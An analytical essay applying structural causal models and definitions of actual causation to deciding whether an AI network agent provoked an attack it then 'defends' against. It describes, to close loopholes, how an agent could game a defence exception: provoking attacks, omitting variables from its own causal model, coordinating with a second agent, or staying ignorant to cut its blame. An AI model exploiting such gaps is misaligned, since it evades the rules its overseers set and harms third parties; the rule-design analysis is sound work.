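# Actual Causation and Provoked Attacks: Deciding Whether an AI Agent Induced a Threat

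## The question and the models used to ask it

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about, such as a dropped match and the forest fire it started. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long tried to say exactly when this relation holds. Since about 2000, many of them have used structural causal models, which are small systems of equations that describe what would happen if something changed. This work has a practical use in cases of provoked attack. When someone claims self-defence, it can matter a good deal whether they provoked the attack. The same question arises for AI systems that are allowed to disable other people's machines, or use force, only in defence.

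Suppose an AI agent works under a rule against intruding on others. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses rules of this sort. The AI safety researcher davidad hopes to describe the boundaries around people mathematically, then use the description to state injunctions against harming them or disrespecting their autonomy. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* also counts the firewall around a local computer network as a boundary. A rule against crossing boundaries needs exceptions. In davidad's example, a patient who consents to surgery needs some way to stop an overzealous protector of boundaries from blocking the operation. Ordinary morality also makes an exception for defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) starts from the thought that harming people is a paradigm of wrongdoing but that, as all but strict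 pacifists accept, harming an attacker in defence is sometimes permissible. So whoever writes the agent's rule adds a defence exception, which permits an otherwise forbidden intrusion when it repels an attack.

The exception leaves a gap because it applies whenever an attack is under way, and the agent may be able to bring an attack about. Suppose the agent would gain from disabling a rival's machines, which the rule forbids. If some lesser act that the rule does not forbid would get the rival to attack, the agent can perform that act, wait, and then disable the machines under the exception, without ever breaking the rule as written. The natural repair is to permit the intrusion only if there is an attack and the agent's own earlier conduct did not cause it, but the rule then depends on what "cause" means.

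Criminal law limits self-defence for people who start a fight. An Oregon jury instruction, *UCrJI No. 1109* (Oregon Legislature, 2009), withholds the justification from a defendant who provoked unlawful force intending to injure or kill the other person. A Kansas instruction, *KS 52.240 Provocation of First Force as Excuse for Retaliation* (Law of Self Defense), withholds it from anyone who provoked an attack specifically to use it as a justification. Ethics has similar limits. In *Provocateurs*, the legal philosopher Ferzan (2013) applies one even to the hero of the film *Death Wish*, who poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him. Any such limit needs a test for whether someone started the fight, and that test can't rest on bad intentions alone. If a man sets out to provoke an attack, and a stranger who noticed none of it happens to attack him, the man did not start that fight.

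### This attack, or attacks in general

A causal question can be about a general pattern or a particular case, and it is easy to answer the wrong one here. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is about drowsy driving in general, while "the drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), the source of both examples, calls the general kind "type causation" and the particular kind "token", "singular" or "actual" causation.

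Courts also separate the general question from the particular one. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, blaming its drug Lipitor for their diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs, because a drug that can cause diabetes did not necessarily cause a given patient's. The court found against them on the general question for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, and was willing to consider only the 80 mg dose. They also failed on the particular question in both of the cases picked out for closer attention.

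The defence exception depends on the particular question of whether this act led to this attack. Records of thousands of provocative acts might show that attacks become more common after them. That would be a good reason to discourage such acts, but it would not show that this one led to the attack. Equally, even if hardly anyone reacts to such an act, this person may have done so.

Hitchcock (2021) points out in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that claims of actual causation depend on how events in fact played out, and that people typically make them afterwards, often to settle who is responsible. An agent under a defence exception has less time than a court. It must judge causation after the attack but before its defensive act if the judgement is to govern that act.

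Actual causation is also much harder to define than general causation. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework for causality defines general causation precisely, but a universal definition of actual causation has been hard to find, and some authors have stopped looking for one. The most influential attempts come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who state their definitions in terms of structural causal models.

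### How a structural causal model works

Take an agent that manages a company's network. It probes a rival's servers, sending requests to see which services answer, without getting past the firewall. The rival's operator, a human being, responds with an attack on the company's network. The agent then disables the rival's machines to stop the attack. (Whether such probing is decent behaviour can stay open for now. It is enough that the rule against intrusion doesn't cover it.) Three variables describe the episode, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

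- E, the earlier act: the agent probes the rival's servers.
- A, the attack: the rival's operator attacks.
- D, the defence: the agent disables the rival's machines.

What actually happened is E = 1, A = 1, D = 1.

A structural causal model is a set of variables like these, each with an equation that fixes its value from other variables or from factors outside the model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, illustrate this with a forest fire. Let L be lightning, M an arsonist's match and FF the fire. If either is enough to start a fire, then FF = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, then FF = min(L, M). A diagram with arrows from L and M to FF looks the same in both cases, so it holds less information than the equations. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values of L and M determine FF, but starting a fire in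 some other way does not change whether lightning struck.

Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, and the rest are endogenous. The actual values of the exogenous variables make up the context. In the network example two outside factors matter. One is U, which covers whatever leads the agent to probe or not. The other is R, the operator's response type: a fixed description of how she would act with the probe and without it. The equations are then

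- E = U
- A = R(E), meaning whatever an operator of type R does, given E
- D = A, since the agent disables the machines exactly when the operator attacks.

The variables are ordered E, A, D, and none affects an earlier one. A model with such an order is called acyclic, and the order guarantees exactly one solution in each context. Here, U determines E, E and R determine A, and A determines D. When two sides keep answering each other in a long feud, a modeller can usually avoid a loop by giving every move its own variable.

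We can use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations as they are. To remove the probe, we replace E = U with E = 0, keep the context, and solve again. If the operator attacks only when provoked, this gives A = 0 and therefore D = 0. Because the context is unchanged, the operator has the same type in the imagined case as in the real one, which makes the comparison fair.

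An intervention affects only what is downstream of it. Setting A to 0 gives D = 0 but leaves E at 1, so if the operator had held off, the agent would still have probed. Hitchcock likens this to the philosopher David Lewis's "small miracle", which overrides the usual causes of one event and leaves everything before it unchanged. People sometimes reason backwards, from a missing attack to a missing provocation, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalises the Halpern–Pearl approach to allow for this. Forward reasoning seems right for provoked attacks, since the dispute is over what the agent's act led to.

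Halpern and Hitchcock argue that using a causal model to define causation is not circular, because the equations encode only what would happen under various interventions, and which event actually caused which is a separate question. The network example supports this, since the same three equations hold on a day when the agent never probes and nobody attacks, and on that day nothing caused an attack.

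The choice of variables limits which causes a model can identify. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a forest-fire model with no variable for unattended campfires can never identify a campfire as the cause. Similarly, an agent that models its quarrel with the rival using only A and D will never conclude that it provoked anything. This is a serious weakness if the agent builds its own model.

### Four types of attacker

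If an act either happens or doesn't, and so does the reply, the reply can depend on the act in exactly four ways. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) codes these as the four values of a single response variable. In *On the Probability of Immunity*, Peña (2023) sorts patients into the same four types: those who survive with or without treatment, those who die either way, those who survive only if treated, and those who die only if treated. For the operator, the four types are as follows.

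| Operator's response type | A when E = 1 (probe) | A when E = 0 (no probe) |
|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks only if provoked | 1 | 0 |
| Always attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks only if unprovoked | 0 | 1 |

An operator who attacks only if unprovoked is easy to imagine. She targets networks that nobody seems to be watching, so a probe prevents her attack by warning her that somebody is.

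In the example, the agent probed and the operator attacked. This rules out an operator who never attacks and one who attacks only if unprovoked, because both have a 0 in the "probe" column. The remaining two are an operator who attacks only if provoked and one who always attacks. Their entries differ only in the column for what happens without a probe, which no server log from that day records because the agent did probe. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that nobody can observe an individual's type directly, because nobody ever sees the same individual both with and without the treatment. But the repaired defence exception depends most on distinguishing the two remaining operators.

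Two problems call for different tools. The first is to decide whether the probe caused the attack, given the operator's type and everything else in the model. The second is to find out what her type was. The Halpern–Pearl account addresses only the first. *From Type to Token* (2026) observes that the account takes the whole model, including the context, as given and does not help anyone estimate it.

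Halpern and Hitchcock's forest-fire model is a precedent for treating the operator's psychology as part of the context, since its exogenous variable includes the psychological conditions that determine whether the arsonist drops the match. R includes somewhat more, because it fixes both what the operator did and what she would have done had the agent left her alone. Real operators are less predictable than this assumes. One could write probabilities into the equation for A, but Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this in their models because it leads to complicated definitions. It is simpler to keep the equation exact and treat doubt about the operator as doubt about which row of the table she belongs in.

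### What the example hides

If an operator attacks only when provoked, the probe seems to have caused her attack, because she would not have attacked without it. This answer looks easy partly because of the notation. The equation A = R(E) has the same form as an equation for wood catching fire, so it doesn't distinguish a decision from a physical reaction. But the operator saw the probe in her logs and chose to attack, when she could have blocked the address, complained, or ignored it. Many people would say the attack was her doing alone, however reliably the probe provoked her.

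The operator who always attacks raises a different worry, because she would have attacked with or without the probe. The probe is then not a but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. Suppose she had planned to strike on Friday, but saw the probe on Tuesday and struck within the hour because of it. It would be odd to clear the agent completely because she was already planning an attack. It would be odder still to blame the agent if she never noticed the probe and struck on Tuesday as she had always planned. If A records only whether she attacks that week, both cases fall in the same row of the table.

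The "no probe" column is also underspecified. E = 0 means only that the agent does not probe. The agent could instead sit idle, write to the rival to ask for the information it wants, or cut off the rival's traffic altogether. An operator who would have ignored an idle agent might well have attacked one that cut off her traffic. Her entry in that column therefore has no value until someone specifies what the agent does instead of probing.

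## Definitions of actual causation, applied to a provoked attack

The usual way to decide whether the probe caused the attack is the but-for test, under which the probe is a cause if the operator would not have attacked without it. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which concern liability for injuries, and traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume. In a structural causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if X and Y actually have those values and setting X to some other value x′ gives Y a different value.

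The but-for test misses some causes, and Hitchcock notes that scholars have known this since at least 1925. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) also uses the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy, who both have perfect aim, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle just afterward, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Billy's throw isn't one either. The test therefore implies that neither child broke the bottle, although Suzy clearly did.

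### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern's solution is to repeat the but-for question while holding some of what actually happened fixed. This needs a model with enough detail to tell the two children apart. If the only variables are ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT), then Suzy and Billy play identical roles, as the lightning and the match do in a forest fire that either could start. What distinguishes Suzy is that her rock hit the bottle. So the model gets two more variables, SH and BH, for each rock hitting the intact bottle:

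- SH = ST, since Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH), since Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit first.
- BS = max(SH, BH), since either hit shatters the bottle.

In fact both children threw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

The modified Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition, the latest of the three, can now be stated in full. Take a model M and a context u, let X stand for one or more variables, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

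1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w makes φ false. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The square brackets list the interventions, and ¬φ means that φ does not happen.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

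W, w and x′ together make up the witness, the counterfactual setting that shows that the outcome depends on the cause. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Suzy's throw caused the shattering because, if we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. The same test fails for Billy's throw. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The witness for Suzy is a strange scenario, in which Billy throws accurately and nothing gets in the way, but his rock still doesn't hit. One way to understand it, from Hitchcock, is that Suzy's throw affects the bottle by two routes, one through her own rock and one through Billy's,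 and holding BH at 0 isolates the first.

The original definition (2001) and the updated one (2005) share the first and third conditions but loosen the second, letting the variables in W take values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we can suppose that Billy never threw. But supposing that Suzy never threw would likewise make Billy's throw a cause, so both versions add a sufficiency condition. The outcome must still happen when X has its actual value and W has its imagined values, no matter which of the remaining variables, if any, we restore to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole if we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, then restore BH to its actual value of 0.

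The updated definition is stricter than the original about the imagined values. The outcome must also still occur when we impose only some of them and let the equations determine the other variables in W. This change came from a case in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't fire, and a third kills a prisoner with his own gun. Loading the unfired gun clearly didn't cause the death. The original definition counts it as a cause because we may imagine that the second man fired and the third did not, and the death then depends on the loading. Under the updated definition, we must also try imposing only that the third man didn't fire. The second man still doesn't fire, so the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded, and the loading is not a cause. The modified definition reaches the same answer more directly, because the death doesn't depend on the loading whichever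 variables we hold at their actual values.

The modified version also differs from both older ones in another of Halpern's examples. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. Under the original and updated versions, the antidote caused the survival, because we may suppose that the coffee was poisoned. Under the modified version, we may not suppose this, so the antidote is at most part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's change of heart. A rule about provoked attacks should depend on threats that someone actually made, so the modified version looks like the best of the three for this purpose. From here on, "the HP definition" means the modified version.

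Halpern also compares how hard the three definitions are to compute. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition and Σ₂ᴾ-complete (probably harder) under the original. When causes may combine several events, the problem is D₁ᴾ-complete under the modified definition and D₂ᴾ-complete under the updated one. The amount of computation can therefore grow very fast as variables are added, though it is trivial for a model the size of the network example.

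### An operator who attacks only if provoked

In the network example, A = R(E), and R is now the type that attacks only if provoked. We check each condition in turn to see whether E = 1 is an actual cause of A = 1.

1. The agent did probe and the operator did attack, so the first condition holds.
2. Let W be empty, so that we hold nothing fixed, and set E to 0. For an operator of this type, A = R(0) = 0. The attack does not happen, and the second condition holds.
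3. The candidate cause is a single event. The only smaller part of it is no event at all, and changing nothing leaves A at 1. The third condition holds.

The probe therefore caused the attack. With W empty, the second condition is the but-for test, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. The same steps show that the probe (E = 1) was a cause of the agent's own later intrusion in defence (D = 1), because without the probe there would have been no attack to defend against.

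E = 1 is a cause of A = 1 however freely the operator chose to attack, as long as she would not have attacked without the probe. To include her decision in the model, we add L, for the probe showing up in her logs, and C, for her choosing to attack, so that L = E, C = R(L) and A = C. Setting E to 0 leaves nothing in her logs, so an operator of this type does not choose to attack, and no attack follows. This holds even if, after seeing the probe, she slept on the decision, asked a colleague and almost decided not to attack.

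Her choice is also a cause of the attack, since setting C to 0 gives A = 0. The definition allows an outcome to have many causes. If wood is so wet that it takes both lightning and a match to start a fire, both are causes of the fire. So finding that the probe caused the attack does not reduce the operator's part in it. Anyone who thinks a free choice should break the causal connection between the probe and the attack would have to add a condition, because the HP definition does not include one.

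### Sufficient sets and productive chains

One of the oldest rivals to the HP definition comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. A candidate is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. In the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, the lightning is enough by itself, and removing it leaves nothing in the set to start a fire. The lightning is therefore a cause, and so is the match, even though either could have started the fire without the other.

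Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test looks formal but never defines "sufficient", and that a proper definition needs a causal model. Beckers's *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) gives such a definition. A set of conditions is sufficient for Y = y if the equation for Y gives the value y whenever those conditions hold, whatever values the other variables in the model take. An event is a direct NESS cause of an outcome if adding it to an insufficient set of actual conditions makes the set sufficient. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome. Wright is sceptical of accounts based on structural equations, but Beckers argues that an equation plays the same role as what Wright calls a causal law.

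Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Because she doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, and this, together with Billy's throw, is sufficient for his rock to hit. Spelled out in this way, NESS therefore counts her not throwing as a cause of the bottle breaking. Beckers finds this unacceptable and adds a contrast. In his counterfactual NESS definition, a cause must lead to the outcome along some path of events, and there must be an alternative value of the cause that would not have led to the outcome along that path or any part of it.

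The counterfactual NESS definition is meant for cases in which someone has a backup waiting. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots his victim, and his supervisor would have shot the victim if the trainee had lost his nerve. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative not lead to the outcome at all. The trainee's shot fails that requirement, because his not shooting would also have led to the death, by prompting the supervisor to shoot. Under the counterfactual NESS definition, the path to the outcome matters too. The shot is a cause because it led to the death directly, whereas not shooting would have led to it through the supervisor.

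Other accounts concentrate on how a cause brings about its outcome. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, adopt the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence, which is whether the outcome would have changed, and production, which is the transmission of influence through intermediate events. They pay particular attention to switches. Suppose a railway engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Most people would say that the engineer affected the route but did not cause the arrival. However, if the model has a separate variable for whether the train uses each track, the flip is a cause under the HP definition. If we hold fixed that the train doesn't use the left-hand track and undo the flip, the train uses neither track and never arrives. The flip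 is also a cause under counterfactual NESS, because the train arrives by a different path for each position of the switch.

Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, X = x caused the outcome if some alternative value x′ meets three conditions:

- *Dependence.* Changing X to x′, if necessary along with some other variables W, prevents the outcome, and no smaller set of changes could prevent it. W may contain only variables that would keep their actual values if X alone changed to x′.
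- *Production.* A chain of events leads from X to the outcome. Every event in between must change under those interventions, and must itself be a cause of the outcome by this same definition.
- *Asymmetry.* In the model where X has the value x′ instead, X = x′ does not meet the first two conditions for the same outcome.

The restriction on W keeps the flip of the switch from counting as a cause of the train's arrival. Undoing the flip changes which track the train uses, so we may not hold either track variable fixed. With nothing held fixed, the train still arrives without the flip, so the first condition fails. Suzy's throw meets the first condition because W can contain Billy's throw, which does not depend on hers, and the bottle survives if we set both throws to 0.

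The table shows whether the named event is a cause under each definition. Lee and Bareinboim consider "yes, yes, no" the correct answers, and they believe their definition is the first to give all three using only a structural causal model.

| Definition | Suzy's throw, for the broken bottle | Lightning, for a fire that a match also started | Flipping the switch, for the train's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
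| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Modified HP | Yes | Only jointly with the match | Yes |
| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers–Vennekens | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Productive | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row has a drawback that the table doesn't show. If Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, Lee and Bareinboim accept that the case has the structure of a switch, and that on the simple model her throw did not cause the shattering. They address this by describing the outcome more finely, to include whose throw broke the bottle. The trainee assassin's case has the same form, and so does one that should worry anyone who writes a defence exception. Suppose a second agent stands ready to probe the rival's servers if the first one doesn't. The first agent probes, and the operator, who attacks only if provoked, attacks. Under the productive definition, the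 first agent's probe is not a cause of the attack, because without it the second agent would have probed. Two agents could protect each other in this way, unless the rule takes into account who provoked the attack as well as whether it happened. Under the HP definition, the first agent's probe is a cause, because if we hold fixed that the second agent didn't probe and remove the first agent's probe, the attack doesn't happen.

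When a lone agent probes an operator who attacks only if provoked, the probe is a cause of the attack whichever definition we use. Given the operator's type, the probe was sufficient for the attack, and nothing else in the model was. Without the probe, the attack would not have happened by any other path. If we include the log entry as an intermediate event, it is also a cause of the attack.

### When the links of a chain do not add up

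Someone accusing the agent might argue that the probe caused the attack because the probe angered the operator and her anger made her attack. This argument assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that a cause of an event's cause is always a cause of the event itself. David Lewis built this assumption into his 1973 theory of causation. As Hitchcock formulates the theory, X is a cause of Z if a sequence of events runs from X to Z and each event is a but-for cause of the next.

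In the best-known counterexample, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, since the boulder would otherwise have hit him. But the boulder did not cause him to survive, because it created both the danger and his response, and he would have been safe without it. Lee and Bareinboim's definition gives this answer. The HP definition does too, because holding variables fixed cannot make his survival depend on the boulder. Under NESS, the boulder is a cause of his survival, because that definition counts any chain of direct causes. Beckers uses equations of the same form to prove that NESS causes need not make a difference to the outcome, and his counterfactual version avoids this problem.

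The operator can be in the hiker's position. Suppose she targets networks that nobody seems to be watching, like the operator who attacks only if unprovoked, but also attacks anyone who makes her angry. The probe removes the first motive but supplies the second by making her angry. With G for her anger, the equations are G = E and A = max(G, 1 − E). Both steps of the accusation are true. Without the probe, she would not have been angry, and once she knew that someone was watching, she would not have attacked unless she was angry. But without the probe, she would have thought the network was unguarded and attacked it. Under the HP definition, with these variables, the probe did not cause the attack.

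The argument can also fail in a much more ordinary way, when anger comes in degrees. Suppose the operator was already annoyed with the company and the probe made her furious. The probe caused her fury, and her fury caused the attack in the sense that she would not have attacked if she had been calm. But without the probe she would still have been annoyed, and annoyance would have been enough to make her attack.

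The two-step argument is reliable under two fairly strict conditions: anger is either present or absent, with no degrees, and the probe can affect the attack only through anger. Two but-for links then make the probe a but-for cause of the attack, because removing the probe removes the anger, and removing the anger removes the attack. If either condition is in doubt, the accuser should work out what the operator would have done without the probe. Evidence that the probe made her angry is not enough to establish this.

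### Choosing the variables

A more general objection to all these methods is that the verdict can change with the choice of variables, even when everyone agrees about what happened and what would have happened otherwise. In the example of the operator with two motives, we can add a variable N for her belief that nobody is watching, so that N = 1 − E and A = max(G, N). E, G and A still depend on one another as before, but we can now hold N fixed. If we hold N at its actual value of 0 and set E to 0, the operator is not angry and does not think the network is unguarded, so she doesn't attack. Adding N therefore makes the probe a cause of the attack under the HP definition.

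The extra variable turns the model into a switch, in which the probe selects one of two motives. Hitchcock has a similar example, in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy blocks it. In the simplest model, her throw is not a cause of the window staying intact, but it becomes one under the original HP definition if the model includes a variable for her rock flying through the air. Halpern finds the same effect in the railway example. If a single variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause of the arrival under any HP version, but if each track has its own variable, it is a cause under all of them. Lee and Bareinboim cite a theorem of Halpern's that repeatedly adding variables, without disturbing the existing counterfactuals, can make an HP verdict alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" forever. They prove that their definition avoids this alternation,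 and it also gives the same answer about the two-motive operator with or without N.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, but they deny that these judgements are arbitrary. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and people can in principle check them. The variables are up to the modeller, and there may be good reasons to choose different ones. Asked for the cause of a car crash, a traffic engineer might reasonably name the design of the road, and a sociologist the pub beside it. But the modeller has to justify the choice. A lawyer who blames a crash on faulty brakes must be able to defend the model behind that claim, and the other side needs to know which objections to it are legitimate. In the journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl similarly call the choice of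 model ultimately subjective and partly dependent on the model's purpose.

This reply is reasonable when there are two sides. In the two-motives case, the agent's defender could object that the verdict of the version with N depends on a situation in which nobody probes and the operator still somehow knows that she is being watched. That situation is far-fetched if the probe was her only way of finding out, but less so if she had other sources, in which case there is a stronger argument for including N in the model. Halpern would handle far-fetched situations with a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how typical or norm-abiding they are, but the modeller must then justify the ranking too.

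The reply is weaker when the agent builds its own model, because it could leave out the probe. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and an agent that wants to use its defence exception has a motive to abuse it. The people who write the exception should fix the variables in advance or give the modelling to someone with no stake in the answer.

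However, adding variables can change whether the probe is a cause under the HP definitions only if the operator would have attacked anyway. If the operator would not have attacked without the probe, any larger model that preserves this fact also gives A = 0 when we set E to 0. The probe is then a but-for cause in every such model, and so a cause under all three HP definitions.

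## Attackers who would have struck anyway

An agent accused of provoking an attack can reply that the operator would have attacked anyway. Suppose this is true because she already planned to attack the company that week, and let S = 1 represent that plan. Even then, the reply doesn't settle whether the probe caused the attack, because it is consistent with three different cases.

In one story, the operator never noticed the probe and attacked because she had planned to. The equation for the attack is therefore A = S, which does not include the probe, E. Setting E to 0 leaves A at 1 whatever else we hold fixed, so the probe is not a cause. It is not part of a joint cause with the plan either. She would not have attacked without the plan, so the plan is a cause by itself, and adding the probe to it would violate the minimality condition. These results are the same under all three HP versions.

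In another case, the operator reviews possible targets every Friday and attacks any company that has probed her or that she already meant to attack, so A = max(E, S). This company meets both conditions. The attack is overdetermined, because the probe and the plan are each sufficient for it and both take effect. Under the modified HP definition, the probe alone is not a cause, because removing it leaves the plan, and the attack still happens when S is held at its actual value of 1. Removing both prevents the attack, so the pair is the cause and the probe is part of it. Under the two older versions, the probe is a cause by itself, because we can test its effect while supposing that she had no plan.

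The last story is the case, mentioned earlier, in which the probe led her to strike on Tuesday instead of Friday. Having done the damage, she had no reason to strike again on Friday. This is preemption, and the model needs separate variables for the two attacks, RA for the retaliation and PA for the planned attack:

- RA = E, since she retaliates if the agent probes.
- PA = S(1 − RA), since she carries out the plan if she has one and has not already retaliated.
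- A = max(RA, PA), since either one is an attack.

The actual values are RA = 1 and PA = 0. If we set E to 0 and hold nothing fixed, she attacks on Friday instead. But if we also hold PA at 0, there is no attack, so the probe by itself is a cause. The plan is not a cause, because she retaliates with or without it. The equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy, with the retaliation in place of Suzy's rock.

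### Choosing a convenient model

Substituting the first two of those equations into the third gives A = max(E, S) again, so the models of the overdetermined attack and the preempted plan give the same answer about whether she attacks for every combination of probe and plan. Two other models also give that answer. In one, the planned attack comes first and prevents the retaliation. The other has variables for whether she acted on the probe alone, on the plan alone, or on both. Halpern uses models of these kinds for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. Under the modified HP definition, however, the four models give four different results.

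| What the model records | Is the probe a cause? | Is the plan a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probe, the plan and the attack | Only jointly with the plan | Only jointly with the probe |
| Retaliation that forestalls the planned attack | Yes | No |
| A planned attack that forestalls retaliation | No | Yes |
| Whether she acted on the probe alone, the plan alone, or both | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows differ on which attack actually happened, so we can use evidence to decide between them. Useful evidence would include whether she used tools she had prepared for the Friday attack and whether she struck the part of the network the probe came from.

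Evidence is less useful against someone who leaves variables out of the model. Suppose the Tuesday story is true. The probe is a cause in an accuser's model that includes RA and PA, but only part of a cause in the model of the agent's defender, who omits them. If the defender also treats the plan as a background condition, S becomes part of the context and only E and A remain as variables. The operator is then modeled as someone who always attacks, and the probe is not even part of a cause. The defender's equations are all true, but they describe the operator in less detail.

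Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards disputes over the choice of model as a feature of the approach. He also thinks it is reasonable to leave out the mechanism if nobody cares how the outcome came about. But anyone drafting a defence exception should care, because an agent that triggers a retaliation has done something that an agent whose probe goes unnoticed has not. The exception could require anyone who claims that the operator would have attacked anyway to include variables for both the actual attack and the one that supposedly would have happened. This would stop the agent from clearing itself by leaving variables out, but it would not end all disputes, since extra variables can also turn a harmless switch into a cause.

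The rule's author must also decide whether an agent loses the exception when its action was only part of a cause. If not, two agents can each probe the operator in the same week and both keep their permission to strike back, because neither probe caused the attack by itself. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under the modified definition, so "a cause or part of a cause" is closer to what most people would mean by the rule.

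### Several provocations at once

Suppose that five agents, working for five firms that share a data centre, have each given the operator a grievance, and that she attacks the data centre if she has at least three. Removing one grievance leaves four, so no single grievance is a but-for cause. Under the modified HP definition, any three of them together are a cause, because removing three leaves her with only two. There are ten such sets, and each grievance belongs to six of them.

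In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern grade such cases by degree of responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. In their main example, an election, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has degree 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. With five grievances, we must remove two others before a given one makes the difference, so each has degree 1/3.

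The five degrees of 1/3 add up to 5/3, so they are not shares of the responsibility. If the operator had held only the three grievances she needed, each would have had degree 1. A sixth would reduce each degree to 1/4. An agent could therefore lower its own degree by encouraging others to provoke the operator, even though this would not make an attack less likely.

The degree also doesn't measure how serious a provocation was, since each grievance counts as one. In an example of Halpern's, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it takes 50, the modified definition makes the two companies jointly the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because A's 100 kilograms are enough and B's 60 are not. The older versions also count B as a cause if A could have dumped some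 intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern isn't sure which answer is right, and notes that the law would typically want to call B a contributing cause. Similarly, an agent that adds a minor insult to somebody else's serious provocation would not count as a cause at all under the modified definition.

Nor does the degree separate overdetermination from preemption. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy degree 1/2 for the broken bottle, although she is its only cause, because the bottle's breaking depends on her throw once we take away Billy's. The same count gives the probe degree 1/2 both when the operator had two reasons to attack on Friday and when she retaliated on Tuesday. (This assumes that we set aside the strange scenario in which Billy throws accurately and misses, or the planned attack simply fails to occur. If we allow it, no changes are needed and the degree is 1.)

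Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of degree of responsibility. They account for knowledge separately with degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should expect an act to have, given what they know beforehand. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one has live bullets and nobody knows who. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. If an agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an operator attacks only if provoked, and otherwise expects her never to attack, its degree of blame for probing her is 1/4. It may be more appropriate to base blame on what the agent should have known, as Chockler and Halpern suggest courts do with doctors. Otherwise an agent could reduce its blame by not finding out how the operator tends to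 react.

### Sooner, larger or elsewhere

The retaliation on Tuesday was a different event from the attack planned for Friday, and whether this matters depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose we replace A with a single variable whose value is "no attack", "Tuesday" or "Friday". The value is "Tuesday" with the probe, and "Friday" with the plan but no probe. The probe is then a but-for cause of an attack on Tuesday, but only part of a cause of an attack at some time that week. In the model with RA and PA, the probe was a cause of an attack at some time that week too. Recording both attacks in one variable hides this, just as using a single variable for the track did in the railway example.

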